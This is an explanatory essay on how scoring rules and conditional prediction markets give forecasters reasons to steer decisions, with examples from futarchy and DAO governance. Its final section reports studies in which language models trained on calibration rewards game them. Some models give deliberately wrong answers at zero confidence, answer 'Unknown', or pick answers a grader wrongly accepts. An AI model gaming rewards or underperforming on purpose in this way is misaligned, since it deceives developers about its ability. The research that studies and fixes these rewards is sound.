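Here f′(r) measures how strongly the forecast affects the event's probability. Suppose raising the forecast by ten points raises the true probability by two, and 0.8 is the honest forecast. The forecaster's best report is then 0.9, which makes the true probability 0.82. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, when the influence varies smoothly and in a sufficiently random way, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, they construct rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as the payer likes, provided the forecaster's influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

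### Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem

Boeken and colleagues distinguish two ways a set of conditional forecasts can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about every action the principal might take after reading it, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions the principal then has no chance of taking. The expert who reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B is observationally correct and counterfactually wrong. Similarly, a traffic forecaster could predict a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers would switch to a road where traffic is easier to predict, and only the accurate forecast for that road would be scored.

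With a less sensible decision rule, the expert can also gain by lying about the probability of success for the action that is taken. In one of their examples, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. The principal takes B only if the report for A is at most 0.4 and the report for B is at least 0.4. Honest reports lead to A and an expected score of 0.75. Reporting 0.4 for both leads to B and an expected score of 1 − 0.1875 − 0.0225 = 0.79, even though 0.4 is wrong for B too. Sometimes choosing at random does not by itself remove the incentive to lie. If the principal ignores the reports a third of the time and picks either action with equal probability, the expected score is 0.76 for the honest reports and 0.78 for the false ones.

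Their impossibility theorem generalises the example. It concerns ordinary scoring rules, which use only the forecast for the action taken and that action's outcome. It assumes that the forecast influences the outcome only through the action, but assumes nothing about how the principal turns forecasts into actions. The theorem applies to any such rule under which a slightly wrong forecast on an easy question can outscore a perfect forecast on a hard one, as is true of the Brier and logarithmic rules. For each of these rules, there is some way of turning forecasts into actions under which a false forecast about the action taken outscores the truthful forecast.

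The proof constructs that way of deciding. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5, B succeeds with probability 0.1, and the principal takes B only if the expert reports exactly 0.2 for it. Reporting B's true probability leads to A and an expected score of 0.75, while reporting 0.2 leads to B and an expected score of 1 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.90. A similar construction works when the principal takes every action with some positive probability.

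No real principal would decide like this, so scoring rules designed for a particular decision procedure may still work. But the theorem does mean that a payer cannot expect a standard proper scoring rule to produce honest forecasts without knowing how those forecasts will affect the decision.

### Giving the expert a share of the gain

A principal that always takes the action with the best forecast can fix the problem in the two-action example by adding a bonus for success. The bonus depends only on the outcome, so the expert still does best to be honest about whichever action the principal takes. With a bonus of 1, the expert expects 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 from A and 0.91 + 0.1 = 1.01 from B, and so wants the principal to take A. Any bonus above 0.4 works in this example. A bonus of 1 works for every pair of beliefs, because the honest expected payment becomes 1 + p², which rises with the probability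 of success p.

Oesterheld and Conitzer work out the general form of such payments in *Decision Scoring Rules*. The principal gives or sells the expert shares in the project, at prices that rise as the expert buys more. The expert buys until the next share costs as much as it expects a share to pay, so its purchase reveals that expectation. Suppose a full share pays 1 on success, the expert can buy fractions of a share, and the price per share equals the amount already bought. Suppose also that the expert gives A a 50% chance of success and B a 10% chance. If it recommends A, it buys half a share for 0.125 and expects it to pay 0.25, a profit of 0.125. Recommending B would bring an expected profit of only 0.005. Doubling these payments and adding 1 gives the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 on success.

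Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper rule can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected utility, but nothing else about that action's possible outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, the expected utility determines the probability of success, but when there are more than two outcomes, the principal cannot also reward the expert for accurately forecasting, say, the chance of a ruinous loss.

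Their reason is that any reward for describing the spread of outcomes favours actions with less spread. In one example, the best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier rule whose maximum is 1, an honest forecast for the best action has an expected score of 1/m, while an honest forecast for the bad action scores 1.

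Boeken and colleagues recover the full forecast for the recommended action by assuming that utility runs from 0 to 1 and that the principal knows the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some margin. The principal can then reward the expert with the utility obtained plus the margin times a proper score between 0 and 1. The added score is too small to make a worse action attractive, so the expert recommends the best action and forecasts its outcomes honestly. But the principal must know the margin before it knows which action is best.

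Shares create further problems when there are several experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a mechanism that works whatever each expert might know cannot let anyone profit when the project goes badly, so the principal must forbid short-selling. Prediction markets usually reward traders for how far they move the price towards the truth, but here an expert whose information turns out to be useless can still expect to be paid. Hudson adds that the principal has to define its goals precisely enough to base payments on them. The payments may also go wrong if an outcome changes those goals or the principal's ability to report honestly how well it has done.

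### Paying for accuracy alone

Another repair removes the reward for predictability without paying for success. A perfect forecaster still loses p(1 − p) to chance under the Brier rule, and Boeken and colleagues propose that the payer estimate this loss and subtract it. Suppose the principal can try the chosen action n times independently, for instance by running the same course in n schools, and a share m of the trials succeed. The payer charges the expert

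(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The expected penalty is (r − p)², so an honest forecast has an expected penalty of zero whether p is 0.5 or 0.1. Two trials are enough to make the expected penalty correct, though the individual penalties may then be very noisy.

The expert now neither gains nor loses by steering the principal to B, because reporting 0.05 for A and an honest 0.1 for B also has an expected charge of zero. A small bonus for success would break the tie in favour of A. The method fails for one-off decisions such as a merger or an election strategy, because a single outcome cannot be used to estimate how much of the error was chance.

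### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution keeps a symmetric rule and a principal who always takes the best action, but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster receives its own score on the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the rewards sum to zero. An easy question raises everyone's score equally, so no forecaster gains from it.

In Hudson's main version, the principal is optimistic, believing the most favourable forecast it receives for each action. In the earlier example, the probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, and here two experts both know them. If both are honest, the principal takes A and each expects a payment of zero. If one reports 0.05 for A, the principal still takes A because the other reported 0.5, and the liar expects to lose 0.45², or about 0.20. If both report 0.05 for A, the principal takes B, but either expert could switch to 0.5,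 get A chosen and expect to gain about 0.20.

Going by the more optimistic report also protects against exaggeration. Suppose both experts say that B has a 0.6 chance of success when the true chance is 0.1. If one corrects its report, the other's report still makes B the top choice, and the honest expert expects to outscore the other by 0.25. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes its preferred action and all the forecasters are honest about it, though they need not be exactly honest about the other actions. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule achieves this only if its payments sum to zero, up to a constant.

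The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. When they don't, an expert can again gain by steering the decision to a subject on which it knows more than its competitors. Suppose both experts agree that A has a 0.5 chance of success, but one knows that B has a 0.3 chance while the other sincerely reports zero. If the better-informed expert is honest, the principal takes A and the payments are zero. If that expert instead reports 0.51 for B, the principal takes B. The expert then expects a score of 0.746 against its rival's 0.70, so it gains by exaggerating, while the principal gives up a 0.5 chance of success for a 0.3 chance.

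Hudson tested the idea by training small models in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately rewarding them for influencing the decision. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions that the simulated principal chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off early. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and utility both kept rising. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. In one version, the two competing predictions came from the same network, with some of its internal units randomly dropped for each prediction, so they disagreed somewhat. This is mild evidence that small differences in information are harmless, but two copies of one network differ far less than two human experts with separate sources.

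Competition does not ensure that the forecasters cover the outcomes that matter. In an example from *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), a principal deciding whether to replace some software values four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0, where the last two are a minor and a major failure. If the principal asks only about "failure" and assumes the two kinds are equally likely, they value any failure at 2.5. An honest forecast can then lead to the wrong choice because it leaves out how severe the failure is likely to be. The paper uses joint scoring rules to decide which outcomes an expert should forecast.

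Several experts can also help without competing, if none of them can predict the decision. The agents in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) report at the same time, without seeing the reports theirs will be scored against. A fixed rule turns the reports into a decision, but each agent still sees every decision as possible. Under certain conditions on what the agents believe about each other, this uncertainty has the same effect as randomising the decision, and honesty remains strictly best. An agent who could predict the other reports would not face this uncertainty.

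### Forecasting a proxy

A principal can score forecasts of a signal it already holds instead of forecasts of the action's outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a company choosing between two product lines. The company has a noisy private signal about one of them, such as the result of a small trial. Its experts forecast whether that signal is favourable, rather than whether the product will succeed, and the company scores them as soon as the last report is in. It then combines the reports with its signal and takes the best action. Since the decision has no effect on the scores, the experts have no reason to influence it.

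In the simulations, an expert's or the company's signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who believes that an action has probability p of success should therefore report 1/3 + p/3. Even an expert who is certain of success should report only 2/3, and the company must know how the signal relates to success to convert the report back. Scoring against the signal also weakens the incentive to estimate accurately, because an error of d in the expert's estimate of success shifts the report by only d/3. Under the Brier rule, that lowers the expert's expected score by d²/9 instead of d². Experts also earn nothing for forecasts about a product on which the company has no signal.

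Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that a principal with no signal of its own get one from an expert. It can give one expert a share of its gain in return for a signal, then have the other experts forecast that signal. Or it can get signals from two experts by rewarding them for agreeing and penalizing agreement that carries no information. Both methods fail if an expert who supplies a signal colludes with those who forecast it.

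Wang and Pfeiffer simulated the basic version with three learning agents. After about five million steps, the principal chose a successful action as often as a statistical benchmark that could see all the signals. However, the simulated signals were independent given the action's true quality, whereas real experts and companies often read the same market reports and may share the same mistakes. An expert who knew that a report had misled the company would earn more by forecasting the company's mistaken signal than by sharing what they knew about the product.

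## Called-off bets in conditional prediction markets

The principal in the previous section paid a few chosen experts for forecasts, but anyone can take part in a prediction market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who gives the event probability p expects to profit by buying below p dollars and selling above it. In a conditional market, the organizer calls off the bets and returns the money if a specified condition does not occur.

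The economist Robin Hanson described in 1999 how such markets could guide decisions. A company's board could open two markets on its future share price, one where bets stand only if it fires the chief executive and another where they stand only if it doesn't, and then choose the option with the higher price. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says he soon named the idea *futarchy* when applied to government. A rich trader might steer the decision much as the lone expert did, but the main dispute over futarchy is about traders who cannot move the price.

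### What a refundable contract is worth

Suppose a contract costs x dollars and stands only if condition D occurs. The buyer's expected profit is

P(D) · [P(yes | D) − x] + P(not D) · 0.

The chance of D scales the expected profit but does not change its sign, so the buyer should pay up to P(yes | D), as if D had already occurred. This limit is the r* from the section on outcome-dependent scoring, with w1 and w0 as the chances that D occurs when the answer is yes and when it is no.

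Someone deciding whether to bring D about needs a different number, the probability of a yes if they do so. The two probabilities are equal only if the occurrence of D gives no information about anything else that affects the outcome.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which they differ. Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush are running for US president, and voters want to know which of them would make a North Korean nuclear attack less likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and in each of them the election result has no effect on whether North Korea attacks.

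| State of the world | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power and attacks | 1 state | 1 state |
| Kim stays in power and does not attack | 1 state | 1 state |
| Rebels overthrow Kim, no attack | 1 state | 2 states |

The chance of an attack is 2/7 whichever candidate the voters elect. But an attack happens in one of the three states of the world where Clinton wins and in one of the four where Bush wins, so the conditional prices are 33 and 25 cents. Voters who follow these prices will choose Bush, even though doing so doesn't reduce the chance of an attack. Kim's survival makes both an attack and a Clinton victory more likely, and the prices reflect that correlation. Every trader in the example already knows this, so better-informed traders would not help.

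People can misread real conditional prices in the same way. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger dynomight discusses a play-money market that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Related markets implied a 5.4% chance if it did not. The gap could reflect the risk of fighting between NATO and Russian aircraft, or the fact that leaders willing to declare a no-fly zone would probably take other risks too.

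### Letting the price decide

Anders_H thought voters could solve the problem by firmly committing to choose the president by the closing prices alone, because Kim's fate could then affect the choice only through those prices. In 2025, dynomight rejected this remedy with an argument involving coins.

Suppose a coin has either a 60% or a 20% chance of heads, and a trader considers both equally likely, so the trader's honest estimate is 40%. The organizer will flip the coin only if contracts on heads close above 50 cents. Other traders are studying the coin, and this trader expects the price to close above 50 cents nine times in ten if the chance of heads is 60% and one time in ten if it is 20%. The flip then goes ahead half the time, and when it does, the chance of heads is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 56%.

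A trader who buys at 50 cents gets a refund half the time and otherwise gains 6 cents on average, for an expected profit of 3 cents. If the flip always went ahead, the same purchase would lose 10 cents on average. So the trader profits by bidding 10 cents above their own estimate, because the other traders' work screens out many of the bad coins.

Defenders of futarchy point out that this works only for a trader who doesn't change the decision. Someone who rates a coin at 40% and pushes its price from 49 to 51 cents, without having learned anything, causes the coin to be flipped and expects to lose 11 cents on each contract bought at 51. Nobody should push a contract into the lead unless they think it deserves to be there. The defenders conclude that the prices of options that are unlikely to win may be wrong, but the leading price should be sound. In reply, dynomight agreed that a trader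 who knows they are bidding last should bid honestly, but argued that a market in which everyone waits to go last would gather little information.

The same writer offered a proof that no change to the payouts can fix the incentive. Suppose two traders both expect the price to clear the threshold half the time, and both give the coin a 60% chance of heads when it does. When the price falls short, one puts the chance of heads at 20% and the other at 50%. Their overall estimates are 40% and 55%, but they expect the same payoff under any payout formula, because they disagree only about cases in which they get their money back. No formula can therefore lead both to bid their overall estimates. The first version of the proof assumed only that the traders agree on the average outcome when the bets stand. A reader found that this left a gap, which was closed by requiring the traders to agree on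 all the probabilities in those cases.

The theorem is sound, but it addresses the level of a price. Futarchy uses a separate market for each option, and its defenders argue that it needs only the better option to have the higher price, even if the price levels are wrong.

### A wrong ranking and a good decision

The ranking can also be wrong, as an experiment with two coins shows. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. The organizer will flip the coin with the higher closing price, and will reveal which side B always lands on 24 hours before the close. Hanson recounts that Bolton Bailey ran this experiment, and traders bid B far above A even though A was slightly more likely to land heads given what they knew.

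The traders were right to do so. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get their money back, so a contract on B was worth nearly $1. Even if the organizer flipped the wrong coin one time in ten, the contract would still be worth 93 cents.

Yet following the closing prices works very well here. The organizer flips B if it always lands heads and A otherwise, and gets heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 84% of the time. A day before the close, the price of B was biased and the ranking was wrong, but the organizer's decision was better than any possible before the news.

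In a second version from dynomight, the decision can come too early. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and the same chance that the organizer reveals B's nature. Before the reveal, a contract on B is worth 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the organizer flips B even though A would have been slightly better.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by one percentage point, but the loss can be larger. If B has only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, its contract is still worth 0.45/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 62 cents, which is more than A's 60.

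| Policy | Heads if the market closes before the reveal | Heads if it closes after | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flip A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Follow the prices | 45% | 78% | 61.5% |
| Flip the coin with the better honest estimate | 60% | 78% | 69% |

Hanson concedes that the prices in both of dynomight's cases are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake, but he denies that futarchy must produce such cases. He argues that they arise only when traders learn something after setting prices and before the decision. His remedy is to hold a market just before each moment at which the organization might decide, with "wait" as one of the options. Traders would then know that no news could arrive before the flip, and would price the 45% coin at 45 cents. This requires an organization that can control when it decides and can keep news from arriving between the market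 and the decision.

### When following the prices does harm

In the table, following biased prices still beats always flipping A because A's chance of heads is fixed. B's price equals the share of heads among the flips of B that go ahead, so if that price is above 60 cents, those flips do better than A on average. This reasoning does not hold when the value of the alternative also varies.

Suppose a board knows which of two equally likely situations its company is in, and traders do not. In the first, the shares will be worth $80 if the board fires the chief executive and $50 if it doesn't. In the second, they will be worth $90 if it fires the executive and $100 if it doesn't. The board fires the executive only in the first situation, so the conditional prices are $80 for firing and $100 for keeping. But averaged over both situations, the shares would be worth $85 if the executive were fired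 and $75 if not. A board that had no inside knowledge and followed these prices would keep the executive and give up an average of $10 a share.

Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* gives a similar example but calls it a worst case, and plots other relationships between the two values to argue that such reversals are rare. It also says that causal and conditional estimates differ only when the decision uses information that prices don't reflect. If so, the solution is to let the market decide or let insiders trade.

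Some critics deny that this is a cure, because a market can produce the misleading correlation by itself. Suppose there is a proposal to build a bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. A measure of national welfare will be 100 in good times and 60 in bad times, both equally likely, and the statue would lower it by 2 in either case. Traders expect the statue to pass in 80% of good times and 20% of bad times, because they would approve such a luxury only when they were confident. The contract conditional on approval is then worth 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90, while the one conditional on rejection is worth 68. The statue therefore passes by a margin of 22 points, even though it lowers welfare by 2. A useful bailout could fail for the opposite reason, since its approval would signal a coming crisis.

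These critics call futarchy parasitic because traders benefit from the link between statues and booms while the public pays for the statue. A trader with private news about the economy can concentrate on the contract that is likely to stand and avoid tying up money in one that will probably be refunded. The distortion is largest when traders are most uncertain about the economy, which is also when a market would be most useful for pooling what they know.

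But the figures of 90 and 68 hold only if approval still carries news about the economy when traders make their last trades. If everybody can already see that the statue will pass, they learn nothing new from its approval. The approval contract is then worth only 78 and the rejection contract 80, so traders can profit by selling approval at 90 and buying rejection at 68 until rejection is priced higher. The statue problem therefore also arises only when prices, news and decision come in the order that Hanson warns against. He would measure prices over a short, announced period and pay traders extra to reveal information just before it. The critics think some news will always remain, because each trader knows things that others don't.

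*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes instead to let bets stand only in a small share of cases, chosen at random, in which the organization makes its decision by lottery. EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends whatever action would be the best news to learn that one had taken. A lottery avoids the problem because its result is not evidence about anything else that affects the outcome. The post also claims that real markets already work this way, because leaders are somewhat random. When President Trump announced tariffs, for example, share prices fell partly because he might not reverse them. The claim about leaders is weaker than the proposal, because an erratic decision may still be evidence about what will follow. The temperament that leads someone to declare a no-fly zone may also affect what they do next.

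### Futarchy in use

Most working examples come from decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that manage shared funds through software on a blockchain. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* describes MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, as the first to use futarchy in governance at scale. Traders there set one price for a DAO's token if a proposal passes and another if it fails. The proposal passes if the first price is high enough relative to the second. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that MetaDAO had taken on at least a dozen teams.

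*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) examines how people could exploit such a system. In one example, someone asks a DAO for $600,000 to run a growth campaign. The campaign is worth $1.2 million to token holders if a large exchange joins it, which has a 20% chance, and $100,000 otherwise. Funding it therefore loses them $280,000 on average. But if traders expect the request to pass only when the exchange joins, the price conditional on passing reflects a gain of $600,000, or 2% of the token's price, which is just enough to clear a 2% hurdle.

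The post acknowledges that this effect is self-limiting. With these figures, any chance that the campaign passes without the exchange pulls a fair price below the hurdle. Without a hurdle, the campaign would stay ahead as long as fewer than 30% of the campaigns that lacked the exchange passed, and passing campaigns would then still gain on average. Token holders lose overall only if the price overshoots. The post explains that informed traders might let this happen because they can buy the contract cheaply and place an order to sell near the hurdle. If the price climbs that far, they sell at a profit, and if the proposal fails, they get their money back.

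Refunds also make failed manipulation cheap. Suppose someone requests a useless $1 million consulting fee and has to hold the token's price 4 cents above its fair value for the request to pass. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the manipulation costs $400,000 and the profit is $600,000. If the request fails, the manipulator gets a refund and loses only the cost of submitting the request. One reply to the post called the danger more theoretical than practical, because holders would expect a DAO that approved one such payment to approve others, and would sell at much lower prices than the fee alone would justify.

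Nobody knows how often any of this happens. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported in October 2026 that decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs. That is evidence of adoption, but not that the decisions were good. Token prices after a decision can't alone show whether it was a good one, because nobody observes what the token would have been worth under the other choice.

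In 2025, the blockchain network Optimism tried to compare a play-money market directly with its Grants Council. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, each picked five projects to receive 100,000 of the network's OP tokens, with the goal of increasing the value of the assets that users deposit on a group of related networks. After about three months, the market's picks had grown more than the Council's.

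Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* then found that the projects' growth before the grants seemed to explain their growth afterwards. It cautioned that the sample was small and that the grants might have affected other projects too. One would expect this pattern from conditional prices, because a trader forecasting how much a project will grow if it receives a grant has reason to back one that is already growing, whether or not the grant helps.

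The forecasts were far too high. A commenter on Optimism's preliminary findings put the predicted increase at about $239 million and the actual increase at about $31 million, but warned that currency movements could have affected the figures. The comparison may also have been unfair to the Council. One Council member, commenting on Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, objected that the Council had to rank the projects by expected growth without seeing how they planned to use the money, although its main job was to judge such plans.

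## When the forecaster chooses what it will be scored on

An expert or a trader can change which forecasts count only by influencing someone else's decision. A language model that answers a question and states its confidence has more direct control, because it writes the answer whose correctness it is forecasting.

Suppose a developer wants honest confidence and trains the model on the Brier term alone, −(r − y)². Here r is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This equals the Brier score used so far minus 1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best report is r = p, and the expected reward is −p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 that is −0.21. But the model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "banana" for the date of a treaty, and state a confidence of 0. The reward is then 0, the highest possible.

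This is a perfect forecast, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence is 0. The expert in the two-action example gained by steering the principal towards a likely failure, because likely failures are easy to predict. Here the forecaster can guarantee a failure on every question, and an honest attempt scores as well only if its answer is certain to be right.

### Paying for correct answers too

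Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, repair this by adding a point for a correct answer, so that the reward is y − (r − y)². A correct answer then pays 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one pays −r². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] − (1 − p)r² = p² − (r − p)².

For any given answer, the model still does best to report its honest confidence, and its expected score is now p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be correct. Apart from a constant, this scoring rule is the same as the payment that kept the expert honest in the two-action example, which was a Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success.

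If the developer multiplies the Brier term by k, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. Doubling the term gives 2p² − p, which is negative below p = 0.5. The doubled reward is still proper, because r = p remains the best confidence for any given answer, but it can favor an answer that is less likely to be correct.

The table shows what an honest attempt is worth under four rewards. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all four.

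| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier term alone | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Correctness + Brier term | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Correctness + doubled Brier term | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Correctness + logarithmic term | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 |

Damani and colleagues show that other proper rules can replace the Brier term if the gap between their scores for correct and wrong answers is bounded. The logarithmic rule has no such bound. With a weight of 1, it gives a deliberate error a higher expected score than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65.

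### The general condition

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards encourage both honest confidence and correct answers. Let f(r) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one.

To encourage honest confidence, f must rise with r and g must fall, and at each r, f must rise (1 − r)/r times as fast as g falls. This is the usual condition for a proper rule. To encourage honest effort, a correct answer must also score at least as high as a wrong one at the lowest confidence the model can state.

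It is enough to check the lowest confidence. An honest attempt at confidence p has expected score V(p) = p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p), where f and g are the scores for correct and wrong answers. For a proper rule, the slope of V is f(p) − g(p), which never decreases as p rises, so if it isn't negative at p = 0, it isn't negative anywhere. The reward that Damani and colleagues propose just passes, because correct and wrong answers both score 0 at zero confidence. With the doubled Brier term, the reward fails, because a correct answer at zero confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0.

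The doubled term can reward a model more for giving up than for improving. The value of an honest attempt falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.125 at p = 0.25, then climbs back to 0 at p = 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would gain a little by becoming more accurate, but more by giving up.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, a small language model, and ran fewer experiments on Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B). They took questions from two collections of maths problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and from HotpotQA, which supplies ten passages with each question, only two of them relevant. They also made HotpotQA-Modified by removing two passages from each question. Easy questions keep both relevant passages and medium ones lose one. Hard ones lose both, so the model has to rely on what it already knows. They did not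 divide rewards by their standard deviation, to avoid the distortion that Bereket and Leskovec had found.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 after training. The last three columns are the easy, medium and hard questions of HotpotQA-Modified.

| Training reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 42.4% | 65.7% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
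| Brier or logarithmic term alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier term | 66.8% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + doubled Brier term | 67.1% | 0.0% | 65.1% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic term | 63.4% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × logarithmic term | 66.6% | 43.3% | 65.4% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

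When the model was trained on the Brier term alone, it almost never gave a correct answer, but its calibration error on DeepMath was only 0.005, compared with 0.57 after training on correctness alone. A developer who tracked only calibration would have picked the model that was almost never correct. Under rewards that favour giving up, some responses at the end of training were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

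On HotpotQA-Modified, the doubled Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this kind of failure if average accuracy rose during training.

Much of the pattern fits the thresholds of 50% for the doubled Brier term and 65% for the logarithmic one. A model that cannot tell which questions it will get right gains by giving up on all of them if its overall accuracy is below the threshold. With training on correctness alone, accuracy on DeepMath was below both thresholds, and both rewards produced total failure on that dataset. Accuracy on BigMath and HotpotQA was above both, and little changed. In HotpotQA-Modified the model can see which passages are missing, so it can give up selectively. Its 63% accuracy on the easy questions lies between the two thresholds, and on those questions it kept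 most of its accuracy under the doubled Brier term but lost most of it under the logarithmic one.

The thresholds don't fully explain when models give up. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model answered 32% of questions correctly with or without the doubled Brier term, although it would have scored higher by giving up on most of them. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when models start to do so.

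The doubled Brier term in effect rewards a model for declining questions it has less than a 50% chance of getting right. This may be desirable, but the model can stop attempting questions before it has learned to answer them. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 started at 16% accuracy. When trained on correctness alone, it reached 53% on the easiest third of the questions, but when trained with the doubled Brier term, it stopped attempting even those.

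The last row of the table shows that a developer can make the logarithmic rule safe by restricting it. Tan and colleagues set a minimum confidence of 1/202 and gave the logarithmic term a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A correct answer at the lowest confidence then scores 0, slightly more than a wrong one, so the rule gave the model no incentive to stop trying to answer correctly.

### Does the repair cost accuracy?

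In theory, adding the Brier term to a correctness reward doesn't reduce accuracy, because the most accurate answer, given with an honest confidence, maximizes the combined reward. In the first experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from their modified version of HotpotQA. Accuracy was slightly lower with the combined reward than with correctness alone (62.1% against 63.0%), and calibration error was much lower (0.03 against 0.37). On six other datasets, average calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward, 0.46 with correctness alone and 0.40 before any training.

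Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger cost when they trained three models on maths with both rewards.

| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier term | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, with Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B (distilled from DeepSeek-R1) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

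The theorem concerns the best possible policy, not the one that training reaches, so the Llama model's loss of seven points doesn't contradict it. Tan and colleagues have a starker example, a reward that gives r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. It meets both of their conditions, but accuracy on DeepMath was only 26%, against 42% when only correctness was rewarded. One possible reason is that this reward is steep where the model starts and flat where it needs to improve. Before this training, the model's average stated confidence on DeepMath was 93%, and a wrong answer at that confidence earns about −1.7. At low accuracy, the expected reward for an honest attempt is only about p²/2, half of what it is under the reward that Damani and colleagues use.

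Lee and Lee recover some of the accuracy by asking the model for a second confidence, q, in its reasoning. They subtract a multiple of (r − q)² when the answer is correct and a multiple of q² when it is wrong. This lowered calibration error for all three models, but the extra terms make the reward improper. If both multiples are 1, the confidence that maximizes expected reward for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct is 0.7/(1 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.58. Lowering confidence can help models that are still overconfident, as these were, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

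All these rewards also depend on the grader marking answers correctly, and a model that can choose its answer can choose one the grader will wrongly accept.

### What an unanswered question should be worth

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) finds that most popular benchmarks for language models work this way, and argues that this scoring encourages models to make things up. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that its accuracy is slightly lower.

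If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is positive when p is above L/(1 + L), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but that penalty gives a threshold of 67%. An examiner can create the same incentive without penalties by giving t points for a blank, where t is the threshold.

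Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tested this on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped the other three models too. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had left every question blank.

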